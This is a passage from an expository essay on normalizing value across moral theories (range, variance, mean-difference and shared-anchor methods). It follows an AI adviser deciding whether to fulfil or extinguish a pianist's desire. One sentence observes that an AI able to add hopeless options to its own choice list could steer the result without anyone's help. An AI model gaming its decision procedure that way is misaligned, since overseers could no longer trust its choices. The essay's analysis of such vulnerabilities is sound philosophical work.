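On the narrow version, the result depends heavily on which other options are on the list. Suppose the system can only fulfil the woman's desire or extinguish it, not leave it frustrated. The gap between these two options is 1 on the satisfaction theory and c on the extinguishing theory, so k = 1/c. Then k × c is always 1, so the system should follow whichever theory it finds more credible, however small c is (as long as it isn't zero).

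This seems wrong when c is small. If c is 0.1, an extinguishing theorist objects only mildly to a fulfilled desire, yet the method gives that objection as much weight as the whole difference between best and worst on the satisfaction theory. With leave on the list, the system should fulfil the desire if p exceeds 0.167, but without leave, only if p exceeds 0.5. At p = 0.4, removing leave switches the choice from fulfil to extinguish, although leave is the worst option on both theories.

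Adding an option can also reverse the choice. Suppose the system's credence in the satisfaction theory is 0.6 and its version of the extinguishing theory is the pure cessation view. If it can only fulfil or extinguish the desire, it should fulfil it. If it can also leave the desire frustrated, k is 2 and it should extinguish it. A fourth option, giving the woman nine new desires and frustrating all ten, scores −10 on both theories. This option raises the satisfaction theory's range to 11 and the extinguishing theory's to 10, so k falls to 1.1 and the system should fulfil the desire again.

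| Options | Range, satisfaction theory | Range, extinguishing theory | k | Expected score of fulfil (extinguish = 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fulfil, extinguish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | fulfil |
| the same, and leave | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | extinguish |
| the same, and ten frustrated desires | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.16 | fulfil |

Nobody who accepts either theory would choose the fourth option. It changes the result only because it makes the two ranges more alike. Both scales now reach down to −10, so the one that also reaches up to 1 is only slightly longer, and the extinguishing theory's units need to be scaled up only slightly. A less extreme option with only two new desires would also change the result, since k is 4/3 with three frustrated desires.

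MacAskill and colleagues discuss *Contraction Consistency*, a principle that rules out such reversals. It requires that if some options drop out and the best ones remain, those are still the best. They admit that narrow methods violate the principle, but doubt that this is a serious fault. One worry is that a trader could exploit someone who chooses this way by leading her through swaps that leave her worse off. They cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that disputes this. Another worry comes from elections, where voting rules that violate the principle encourage people to misstate their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories aren't agents and can't vote tactically.

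Neither reply helps if somebody else controls the list of options. A relative who wants the pianist to keep playing could get that result by suggesting a plan so bad that nobody would follow it. An AI that can add to its own options could do the same without anyone's help.

### Conflicts between decisions

Because k changes from one decision to the next, a series of choices can be worse than another available series on every theory the agent takes seriously. Tarsney, following a detailed critique by Sepielli, regards this as one of several fatal drawbacks of Lockhart's principle.

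To see how this happens, suppose the pianist also wants an expensive house, with strength 0.9, and that on the extinguishing theory this desire is equally bad whether it is fulfilled or frustrated. Her desire for concerts has strength 1, with c = 0.8. The system's credence in the satisfaction theory is 0.6. It must either fulfil or extinguish the desire for the house, so it follows the more credible theory and fulfils it. In a separate decision about the concerts, it can also leave the desire frustrated. In that decision, k is 2 and fulfilling the desire scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 × 0.8 = −0.04, so the system extinguishes it.

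The woman now has her house and no longer wants to perform. This outcome is worth 0.9 on the satisfaction theory and −0.9 on the extinguishing theory. If the system had instead extinguished her desire for the house and fulfilled her desire to perform, the outcome would have been worth 1 and −0.8, which is better on both theories. The system could have foreseen this.

Other methods also have this problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several approaches that avoid comparing values between theories, including variance normalization, can recommend choices that are worse in expectation according to every theory.

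Narrow methods can even lead an agent in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, R, S and T, in which an agent has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When she has only two options, any narrow statistical method has to score the better one on each theory as, say, 1 and the worse one as 0, so she should choose the option that is better on theories with more total credence. Between A and B, she should choose B, which is better on R and T, with a total credence of 0.7. Between B and C, she should choose C, which is better on R and S, also with 0.7. Between C and A, she should choose A, which is better on S and T, with 0.6. So she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The proof doesn't depend on using the range, so it also applies to a narrow method based on variance.

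Two theories can't produce a circle in this way. When the agent chooses between two options, she follows the more credible theory's ranking and uses the other theory only to break ties. This gives a single ranking of all the options, so her choices can't form a circle. (If her credences are equal, she is indifferent whenever the theories disagree, but she still won't go in a circle.) At p = 0.6, the system would choose fulfil over extinguish and extinguish over leave, as a satisfaction theorist would. An inconsistency appears only when it has to choose among all three.

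Splitting the extinguishing theory into several versions, with different values of c between 0 and 1, wouldn't create a circle among these options either. Every option in a circle must beat another one, and "leave" beats no other option on any of these versions.

### Setting the scale over all decisions

A broad method avoids these conflicts by keeping k the same in every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that the agent calculate each theory's expected range, averaging over all the sets of options she might face. Suppose the rival theory is the pure cessation view, and the system expects every decision to be about one desire, with the leave option available three times in four. The satisfaction theory's expected range is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, and the extinguishing theory's is 1. So k is 1.75, and at p = 0.6 the system extinguishes the desire whether or not the leave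 option is available.

If it kept this rate for the house and the concerts, it would reverse both choices. It would extinguish the woman's desire for the house, because 1.75 is more than the odds of 1.5, and fulfil her desire for concerts, because 1.75 × 0.8 is 1.4, which is less than 1.5. This outcome is better on both theories.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think an even more important reason to prefer broad methods is that some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a small lie may be nearly trivial for a utilitarian but grave for a Kantian. Narrow normalization can't represent this difference because it gives the theories equal stakes in every decision.

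Broad methods are much harder to use, since an agent usually has little idea where her options fall among all the options she might ever have. Computing the averages also requires probabilities. If she used her current beliefs about which decisions lie ahead, the scale would shift whenever she learned something or made a choice, and she might choose an option knowing she would regret it once the scale had moved. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use her *fundamental prior*, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. They accept that this makes the method difficult to apply, because they want to say which choice is correct and treat the rules people should try to follow as a separate question.

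MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, which tentatively recommends narrow methods and argues that an agent can actually apply them, at least roughly. MacAskill and colleagues reply to the point about stakes, as they did to Sepielli's objection to equal say, that if the theories are truly incomparable, there is no true comparison of stakes to misrepresent.

Both versions pose a problem for the pianist's adviser. A narrow scale depends on which hopeless options happen to be available, while a broad one depends on what the adviser would have expected before it had any evidence. With a broad scale, two advisers could give the pianist opposite advice even if they have the same credences in the two theories and know the same things about her.

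### Why the range?

Sepielli's most general complaint is that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary. Even if theories deserve equal treatment, he asks, why should we equalize the distance from the worst option to the best, and not the distance from the average option to the best? Sen had raised a similar doubt about the zero-one rule, since one could just as well set each person's worst alternative at 0 and the sum of her utilities at 1. If everyone has the same number of alternatives, this amounts to equalizing the distance from the worst option to the average.

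These alternatives give different answers in the model. On the pure cessation view, the three options score −1, 0 and −1, so their average is −2/3, while the satisfaction theory's average is 0.

| Distance made equal | Satisfaction theory | Extinguishing theory, c = 1 | k | Fulfil if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average to best | 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| worst to best | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| worst to average | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.75 |

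At p = 0.7, an adviser who uses either of the first two rules helps the woman reach the stage, while one who uses the third helps her stop wanting it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that equal say can narrow the choice of method. They imagine a theory on which most options are close to the best and a few are terrible, and a second theory that turns the first upside down, with most options close to the worst and a few wonderful. Because of this symmetry, an even-handed method should give the two theories equal weight. Equating the distance from average to best favours the first theory, and equating the distance from worst to average favours the second. The pure cessation view resembles the second theory, since two of its three options are as bad as possible, which is why its units count for most in the last row of the table. Range normalization treats the two theories alike, and one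 geometric measure of a theory's influence also supports it. It is therefore less arbitrary than Sepielli suggests, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of another case.

### Sophie and the murderer at the door

Their case concerns Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can get. The best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining one per cent is in an absolutist theory that divides nearly all options into the permitted and the forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

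If Sophie equates the ranges of the two theories over all possible decisions, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is on the utilitarian theory. Saving a family of four is worth only about four twenty-billionths of the utilitarian range, so even a one per cent credence in absolutism easily outweighs it. She should tell the truth, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that she should do so even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

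Range normalization doesn't give theories equal influence, because the range depends only on the two most extreme options. An ordinary lie takes Sophie almost the whole way from best to worst on the absolutist theory, while ordinary choices cover very little of the range on the utilitarian theory because its extremes are so remote. A theory with only two levels therefore determines nearly every decision.

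Some extinguishing theories would have the same effect. Suppose that, unlike in the model, a life is good only if it is free of desire, and all other lives are equally bad. Suppose that a person can have at most a thousand desires of strength 1, so that the satisfaction theory runs from −1,000 to 1,000. If the concerts are the only thing the pianist wants, fulfilling this desire instead of extinguishing it gains one two-thousandth of the range on the satisfaction theory but loses the entire range on the extinguishing theory. Even with 99 per cent credence in the satisfaction theory, the system should extinguish her desire, because the expected loss from fulfilling it is about twenty times the expected gain.

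Sophie would do better with narrow normalization. If she can only lie or tell the truth, the gap between the two is the same on both theories, so she should lie because she has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism. But if she could also start a war that would kill billions, the utilitarian range would become enormous, her family's lives would again be a tiny part of it, and she should tell the murderer the truth.

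### When there is no limit to desire

The last example arbitrarily limited a person to a thousand desires. Without a limit, the satisfaction theory has no best or worst outcome, because one more fulfilled desire always makes things better and one more frustrated desire always makes them worse. The extinguishing theory has a best outcome, the absence of desire, but no worst one. Both ranges are infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no value for k.

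Sepielli raised this problem for a broad version of Lockhart's rule, which treats the best conceivable options as equally good across theories and the worst as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives classical utilitarianism as an example of a theory the rule can't accommodate. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point about the total view of population ethics, on which adding happy people always improves a world.

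The system cannot determine k by setting a limit on the number of desires and raising it to see where k settles, because the result depends on the ratio of the limit for fulfilled desires to the limit for frustrated ones. If a person can have up to N desires, all fulfilled or all frustrated, the satisfaction theory's range is 2N and the extinguishing theory's is N, so k is 2 however large N becomes. If the limit for fulfilled desires is twice the limit for frustrated ones, k is 3. If the limit for frustrated desires is a hundred times the limit for fulfilled ones, k is 1.01. These values also stay the same as the limits grow in proportion, and neither theory determines which to use. If c is 0.5, the credence needed for fulfil is 0.5 with equal limits, 0.6 in the second case and about 0.34 in the third.

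The result is more one-sided if only one theory is unbounded. Satisfaction theorists who measure welfare by the proportion of desires a person satisfies use a scale from 0 to 1, however many desires she has. If the extinguishing theory's range is N, then k is 1/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The extinguishing theory would then have no influence on whether to fulfil the pianist's desire, even if the system were nearly certain the theory was true.

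Narrow normalization avoids the problem as long as the list of options is finite. It fails if there is no limit on how many new desires the system can give the woman, because then even a single decision has no worst option on either theory.

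## Variance normalization: equating the typical spread of value

Range normalization uses only a theory's best and worst options, so a one per cent credence in absolutism could stop Sophie from lying to a murderer. Variance normalization uses all the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively concludes that it is the best of the statistical methods.

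*Variance* measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of the squared differences between each number and the mean (the average of the numbers). The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. Within a single decision, equalizing variances is the same as equalizing standard deviations.

To apply the method, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, an agent subtracts a theory's mean from each of its numbers and divides the results by its standard deviation. After doing this for every theory, she applies MEC. Subtracting the mean only moves the zero point, so it doesn't affect the choice, but it makes the results *standard scores*, which statisticians use to compare things measured on different scales, such as a pupil's marks in two exams. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* describes a voting system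 based on the same idea, in which each voter rates the candidates from 0 to 100 and the count replaces her ratings with their standard scores.

### The pianist's three options

Suppose that fulfil, extinguish and leave are equally likely to be among the system's options, so that each has the same weight in the averages. On the satisfaction theory they score 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0, the variance is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 0.816. On the pure cessation view they score −1, 0 and −1, with a mean of −2/3, a variance of 2/9 and a standard deviation of 0.471. The standard scores are:

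| | fulfil | extinguish | leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction theory | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Pure cessation view | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Expected score at p = 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −1.04 |

At this credence, the system should help the woman reach the stage. Under range normalization, it should instead help her stop wanting to, because fulfilling her desire is the better option only at a credence above 0.667.

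The exchange rate is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.816/0.471, or 1.73. For other versions of the extinguishing theory it is

k = √(3 / (c² − c + 1))

| c | k, variance | Fulfil if p exceeds (variance) | Fulfil if p exceeds (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.634 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 1.89 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.154 | 0.167 |

The two methods agree at c = 0.5, where both theories space their options evenly. On the pure cessation view, two of the three options share the lowest level and none is in the middle. For a given distance from best to worst, this produces a larger variance than even spacing does, so variance normalization stretches the theory's values less.

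The difference is small here. Variance normalization also shares some of the range method's faults. When the scale depends only on the options in the present decision, adding a hopeless option can still reverse the choice. At p = 0.6 and c = 1, the system should extinguish the desire. If the system could also leave the woman with ten frustrated desires, k would fall to 1.08 and the system should fulfil the desire instead.

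### Distance from an indifferent theory

The case for variance rests on two arguments, each of which tries to make "equal say" precise.

A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice. If we shrink another theory's numbers towards zero, it becomes more like the indifferent theory and its influence fades. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose to measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. To give theories equal influence, they imagine that every theory starts out indifferent and then allow the same total amount of change, up or down, in the values each assigns to the options.

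This distance is geometric. With only two options, A and B, we can plot a theory as a point on a graph, with A's value on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Indifferent theories lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. In one of the paper's examples, a theory assigns −4 to A and 1 to B. The nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), since −1.5 is the mean of the two values. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance to that point is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. A theory that assigns 3 to A and 4 to B is only about 0.71 from the diagonal. To give the two theories equal influence, the agent scales the first theory's values down or the second's up until the distances match.

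With three options the graph has three dimensions, but the procedure is the same. The satisfaction theory is the point (1, 0, −1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the nearest indifferent theory. The pure cessation view is the point (−1, 0, −1), which is 0.82 from the nearest one. The ratio of these distances is 1.73, the same k as before.

This happens because the distance is always proportional to the standard deviation. According to the paper's proof, the two are equal, but with n options the distance is √n times the standard deviation. Within one decision, this factor is the same for every theory and cancels out. It makes a slight difference when an agent averages over decisions with different numbers of options. In the earlier example, where leave is available three times in four, equalizing average standard deviations gives k = 1.54 on the pure cessation view, and equalizing average distances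 gives 1.57.

The more serious difficulty is that distance can be measured in other ways. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. One could instead add the absolute deviations, as when measuring a walk along a grid of streets. The nearest indifferent theory then gives every option the median value, and equalizing this distance gives a method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call MADAM, for *mean absolute deviation around the median*. Or one could count only the largest deviation. The nearest indifferent theory then gives every option the value halfway between the best and the worst, the distance is half the range, and the argument supports range normalization.

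| Measure of distance | Satisfaction theory | Pure cessation view | k | Method it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary distance | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.73 | variance |
| sum of deviations | 2 | 1 | 2 | MADAM |
| largest deviation | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | range |

MADAM and range normalization agree in this model for every value of c, because the distances of three numbers from the middle one add up to the gap between the highest and the lowest. With more than three options, the two methods usually differ.

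The measures of spread differ in how they weigh one large difference in value against many small ones. Suppose there are a huge number of options. One theory sets a single option apart from the rest by 10 units, and another sets a hundred options apart by 1 unit each. If we add the deviations, the second theory has ten times as much say as the first. If we take the largest deviation, it has a tenth as much. If we use variance, the two have almost exactly equal say, because the squared deviations add up to about 100 for each. We can't tell from the idea of equal say which measure is right.

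Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously correct, and that infinitely many measures lie between the other two. In its favour, they point out that it alone in the family treats all directions alike, so rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. That is a good reason to use it in physical space, where no direction is special, but here each axis stands for an option the agent might choose. A rotated axis would stand for an odd blend of options, such as some of fulfil minus some of leave, and it is hard to see why a measure of influence should treat blends and options alike. The argument does exclude the lopsided rules that equalize the distance from average to best or from worst to average, but not range normalization.

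### Voting power

The other argument is based on voting power, an idea from the study of elections. A voter's *voting power* is the chance that her vote decides the result, assuming that all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of votes, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine that an agent becomes slightly more confident in one theory. They ask how likely this is to change her choice if we know nothing about how the rest of her credence is distributed.

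A theory's influence on the agent's decision depends on how far apart it places the options. Suppose that fulfil and extinguish are almost level in her calculation, with extinguish just ahead. If she moves 0.001 of her credence to a theory on which fulfil is better by 1 unit, the shift can overturn a lead of up to about 0.001. If fulfil is better by 2 units, the shift can overturn a lead of up to about 0.002. If all such narrow leads are equally likely, the second theory is twice as likely to change the result. A theory's influence over a pair of options is therefore proportional to the gap it places between them, and its total influence is proportional to the average gap over all pairs. The *mean absolute difference* method, or MD, equalizes this average across theories.

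But some decisions matter more than others to a theory's adherents. For a utilitarian, whether someone pricks a person with a pin matters far less than whether a million people die. So perhaps we should multiply the chance of changing the result by how much better the new choice is according to the theory. That improvement is the gap in value between the two options, and the chance is already proportional to the same gap. Each pair therefore contributes its gap squared, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance.

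The gaps between the pianist's three options are 1, 1 and 2 on the satisfaction theory and c, 1 and 1 − c on the extinguishing theory. These add up to 4 and 2 respectively, so MD gives k = 2 for every c, as range normalization and MADAM do. The squared gaps add up to 6 on the satisfaction theory and c² + 1 + (1 − c)², or 2(c² − c + 1), on the extinguishing theory. Dividing the first total by the second and taking the square root gives the formula for k above.

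This may look circular, because measuring how much better the new choice is on a theory requires a unit for that theory, which is what we lack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the agent to measure the improvement on the same scale that she uses to choose. Doubling a theory's numbers then doubles both its chance of changing the result and the value of the change, so its power is four times as great. Only one scale gives a theory a particular amount of power, so the agent can choose the scales that give every theory the same amount.

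MacAskill and colleagues find this argument more convincing than the geometric one. It also gives a better reason for squaring. In the geometric argument, the squares come from a choice of how to measure distance, while here they appear because the gap affects both the chance of a change and its value. Anyone who agrees that both should count has a reason to prefer variance to MD.

The proof also assumes that the rest of the agent's credence is no more likely to favour one option than another, and that whether an option is available doesn't depend on which others are. Neither assumption holds for the pianist's adviser. Leave is worse than extinguish on both theories, so it is never nearly tied for best. The options of fulfilling and extinguishing a desire also tend to be available together, since both require that someone has the desire.

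If the adviser considers only the race between fulfil and extinguish, the only one that can be close, the gaps are 1 and c. Both versions of voting power then give k = 1/c, and the adviser should follow whichever theory it finds more credible. One can reply that voting power is deliberately abstract, so someone in a safe constituency has as much of it as someone in a marginal one. This abstraction makes sense when writing a constitution for voters one knows nothing about, but it is less clear why an adviser that has already examined both theories should ignore what it has learned.

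Together, the two arguments give variance a modest advantage. It is the only method that both support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it follows from the more natural assumptions in each. Examples don't help much in choosing between variance, MADAM and MD. All three treat a theory and its mirror image alike, and all reduce the influence that range normalization gives to a theory with two well-populated levels. Beyond that, the paper says it is unclear which of the three gives the right results.

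A further argument for variance normalization applies only when people supply the numbers. In ordinary range voting, someone can gain influence by giving every candidate either the highest or the lowest score. The online essay *comparing utilities* presents variance normalization as a way to avoid this incentive to misrepresent one's preferences. At most, this works for voters who don't know how the others will vote. Suppose that the system's credence in the satisfaction theory is 0.6, and that it relies on a colleague for the value of c, which measures how bad fulfilled desires are. The colleague believes that c is 0.5 and wants the system to extinguish the woman's ambition. The system will fulfil it if he answers honestly, but if he claims that c is 1, the threshold rises to 0.634, above the system's credence, and the system will extinguish it.

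### What counts as one option?

The calculations so far have given each option the same weight. This makes the variance depend on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with four options:

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose the agent realises that she can do D in two ways, with no morally relevant difference between them. If she counts them as two options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so she has to compress the second theory's values, which gives it less influence than before. Range normalization doesn't have this problem, since repeating a value leaves the highest and lowest values unchanged.

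It could easily affect the pianist. At p = 0.6, on the pure cessation view, the system should extinguish her desire if its options are fulfil, extinguish and leave. Suppose it then learns that it could remove the desire by conversation or by hypnosis, and counts these as separate options. The exchange rate falls from 1.73 to 1.41, and the system should now fulfil the desire, even though it has only learned of a second way to remove it.

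MacAskill and colleagues respond that options need sizes, which they get from a *measure* that assigns each option a share of the whole, with the shares adding up to 1. If D has a share of 1/4, the two ways of doing it might have 1/8 each, and the variance stays at 54 on both theories. This solves the counting problem. But the agent now has to know the shares, and they can affect her choice more than whether she normalizes by range or by variance.

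### Why rare options count for more

Let e be the share of options that extinguish the desire, and suppose the remainder divides evenly between fulfil and leave. The satisfaction theory's variance is then 1 − e. On the pure cessation view, a share e of options scores 0 and the others score −1, so the variance is e(1 − e). The ratio of the first variance to the second is 1/e, so k is 1/√e. With equal shares, e is 1/3 and k is again 1.73.

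The other columns show how much credence in the satisfaction theory each method requires before the system should fulfil the desire.

| e | k, variance | Variance | Range | MD | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.586 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 1.73 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.846 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

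Variance normalization gives extinction more weight the rarer it is among the options. If only one option in a hundred removes the desire, the pure cessation view assigns the same value to the other 99, so its values vary little. Matching the satisfaction theory's variance then requires multiplying those values by ten, which makes the gap between having the desire and not having it ten times as large.

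This makes some sense if equal say concerns all the decisions an agent might face. An adherent of the pure cessation view is indifferent between nearly all options, so the view rarely affects a choice. Its influence is concentrated in the few cases where a desire could end. Range normalization ignores how common these cases are, so its column never changes. MD and MADAM are even more sensitive to rarity than variance is.

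How the remaining options are divided also matters. Suppose extinguish and leave each have a share of 0.1, while fulfil has 0.8. The satisfaction theory's values then vary less, since most options score 1. The exchange rate falls from 3.16 to 2.13, and fulfil requires a credence of only 0.681.

So an adviser that is 70 per cent confident in the satisfaction theory should fulfil the woman's wish in some of these cases and extinguish it in others, even though her situation and the content of both theories stay the same. Variance normalization can give advice about her only if someone specifies how common the different kinds of option are.

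### Probabilities before any evidence

If these shares came from the agent's current beliefs about the options she will face, the scale would shift over time, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a fundamental prior. The pianist's case shows how awkward such shifts could be. At p = 0.7 the odds in favour of the satisfaction theory are 2.33, and k is below this only if e is above 0.184. Suppose the system updates e to reflect what it has recently done, while still dividing the remaining share evenly. If it fulfils one desire after another, e drifts below 0.184 and the system should start extinguishing desires instead. Once it has extinguished enough of them, e rises above 0.184 again and the system should go back to fulfilling them. Whether the pianist kept her ambition could therefore depend on how the system had treated its previous few clients.

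A fundamental prior avoids this because it never changes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the choice of prior to the wider debate about probability. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting probabilities, so for them an agent's prior is simply a psychological fact about her. Objective Bayesians think that some facts constrain the prior or even determine it.

On the subjective view, the extinguishing theory's weight relative to its rival depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the agent's psychology. That may be tolerable if the scale is only a convention for reaching decisions, but not if it is supposed to represent how the theories truly compare. How bad frustrated desire is on one theory relative to another can't depend on what an adviser happened to assume at first.

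On the objective view there might be a right answer, but the simplest way of finding it, which is to assume nothing, can give different results. One adviser with no evidence might treat fulfil, extinguish and leave as equally likely, which makes e equal to 1/3. Another might first ask whether the desire will survive, give each answer a probability of 1/2, and then divide survival into fulfilment and frustration, which makes e equal to 1/2. On the pure cessation view, the credence needed for fulfil is 0.634 with the first prior and 0.586 with the second, so at p = 0.6 the two advisers disagree about what to do for the pianist.

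The same problem arises when we use the method to compare the preferences of different people, who may have different priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already requires one fixed set of probabilities, by any method, so variance normalization adds no difficulty. That reply works for social choice, but the method does create a new difficulty for an agent comparing two theories of welfare, because she had no other need for a probability distribution over every option she might ever face.

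### Unlimited desires

If a person can have any number of desires, the satisfaction theory's range is infinite and range normalization fails. A measure over options avoids this problem because the theory's variance can still be finite. MacAskill and colleagues explain that this requires the probability of extreme values to fall quickly enough relative to how fast the values grow.

For instance, suppose that an option leaves someone with no desires with probability 1/2, one desire with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on, and that her desires are equally likely to be all fulfilled or all frustrated. The satisfaction theory's variance is then 3 and the pure cessation view's is 2, so k is √1.5, or 1.22, and fulfil requires a credence above 0.551. If the probabilities fall by a tenth at each step, the required credence is 0.580. For priors of this form, it stays below 0.586 however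 slowly the probabilities fall.

The solution doesn't work in every case. If the probability of having n desires is proportional to 1/n³, the average number of desires is finite but the average of its square is infinite. Both theories then have infinite variance, and the method gives no exchange rate. MD and MADAM would still work, because they don't square anything.

### All-or-nothing liberation

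Range normalization gave great influence to the view that a life is good only if it is free of all desire. To see how much influence variance normalization gives this all-or-nothing view, suppose a woman has a hundred equally strong desires, including the one about the piano. On this view, a life in which all of them have ceased is worth 1, and any other life is worth 0. The satisfaction theory is the same as before, so it puts her welfare between −100 and 100.

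With range normalization, k is 200, so fulfilling all her desires is better than extinguishing them all when 100p exceeds 200(1 − p). The system's confidence in the satisfaction theory, p, must therefore be above 0.667.

Variance normalization requires a prior over the options. Suppose that one option in 10,000 ends all the woman's desires, and that in the others each desire is equally likely to be fulfilled, extinguished or left frustrated, independently of the rest. The standard deviation is then about 8.16 on the satisfaction theory and 0.01 on the all-or-nothing view. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two, about 816, so p must exceed 0.891 for fulfilling all her desires to be the better option. At p = 0.8, fulfilling them all is better under range normalization, but removing them all is better under variance normalization.

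That seems to contradict Cotton-Barratt and colleagues and MacAskill and colleagues, who both claim that variance normalization restrains theories with only two levels. Their claim is correct for the kind of theory they have in mind, which places many options at each level. If half the options are at each level, every option is one standard deviation from the mean. The best and worst options are then two standard deviations apart, which is the smallest gap any theory can have.

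When few options are at the upper level, the mean is close to the lower level, where nearly all the options are, and the few good options are far above it. If a share q of options is at the upper level, the gap between the levels is 1/√(q(1 − q)) standard deviations. That is 2 when q is one half, about 10 when q is 1 in 100, and about 100 when q is 1 in 10,000. By comparison, the satisfaction theory's whole range in this example is about 24.5 standard deviations.

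| Share of options that end all desire | Fulfil all if p exceeds (variance) | Fulfil all if p exceeds (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.104 | 0.667 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.449 | 0.667 |
| 1 in 600 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.667 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.988 | 0.667 |

Variance and range normalization give the all-or-nothing view the same influence when one option in 600 ends all desire. Variance normalization gives it more influence than range normalization does if liberation is rarer than that, and less if it is more common. Most traditions that describe complete freedom from desire regard it as very hard to reach, so a realistic prior would probably put the view in the lower part of the table. A theory that permits nearly everything and forbids one unusual act gains influence in the same way, because its lower level is rare.

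The effect is most extreme near the end of the process. If the woman will still have 99 other desires, extinguishing her ambition achieves nothing on the all-or-nothing view, so even a small credence in the satisfaction theory favours fulfilling it. But if the piano ambition is her only remaining desire, losing it raises her welfare from 0 to 1 on the all-or-nothing view, while fulfilling it adds only 1 unit on the satisfaction theory. In this case, when one option in 10,000 ends all desire, the system should help her succeed only if its credence in the satisfaction theory is above 0.9988. Under range normalization, the threshold is 0.995.

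A defender of equal say could accept this. An all-or-nothing theorist has a stake in a decision only when liberation is within reach, which is rare. For the view to have as much overall influence as one that bears on every choice, it must count for a great deal on those few occasions. This defence assumes that the scale is meant to share out influence. If it is meant to measure how good liberation would be compared with a lifetime of fulfilled desires, the result should not depend on the prior, because liberation would be worth just as much to the woman if it were easy to reach.

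## Shared anchors: fixing the scale by a judgment both theories accept

A *shared anchor* fixes the exchange rate between two theories using a difference in value that both recognise. The agent sets this difference equal on the two scales and works out every other comparison from there. This method depends on what the theories' numbers represent, whereas range and variance normalization use only the pattern of the numbers.

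MacAskill and colleagues show the appeal of shared anchors with two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only human welfare and another that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's.

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, after range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

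The theories disagree only about animals, so it is natural to give a human life the same value on both, as in the first two columns. But range normalization cuts the value of a hundred human lives from 100 to 20, so someone who came to care about animals would have to care only a fifth as much about people. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that we can't learn how theories actually compare from methods that ignore the theories' content, though they still recommend such a method for theories that aren't comparable at all.

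They call proposals that rely on agreement between theories *common ground accounts*, and discuss versions by Sepielli, Tarsney and the philosopher Jacob Ross. The pianist's two theories seem to have common ground, since both imply that wanting concerts in vain is worse than not wanting them. But both theories also recognise at least one other difference in value.

### Three anchors for the pianist

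The first anchor is the badness of a frustrated desire compared with no desire. The model gives this difference a size of 1 on each theory. That was only a convention, but the anchor makes it a claim that the difference is equally large on both theories, so k = 1. The system should then fulfil the woman's desire if p/(1 − p) exceeds c. This requires a credence in the satisfaction theory above 0.5 on the pure cessation view (c = 1), and above 0.333 at c = 0.5. Range normalization required 0.667 and 0.5 because it stretched the extinguishing theory's shorter scale, which this anchor does not do.

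The second anchor is the relief of getting what one has been wanting in vain. On the satisfaction theory, the pianist goes from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. On the extinguishing theory, she goes from −1 to −c, a gain of 1 − c. If these gains are equal, k = 2/(1 − c). At c = 0.5, k is 4 and fulfilling the desire requires a credence above 0.667. At c = 0.9, k is 20 and the threshold is 0.947. On the pure cessation view she gets no relief, and no multiple of zero equals 2, so this anchor provides no scale.

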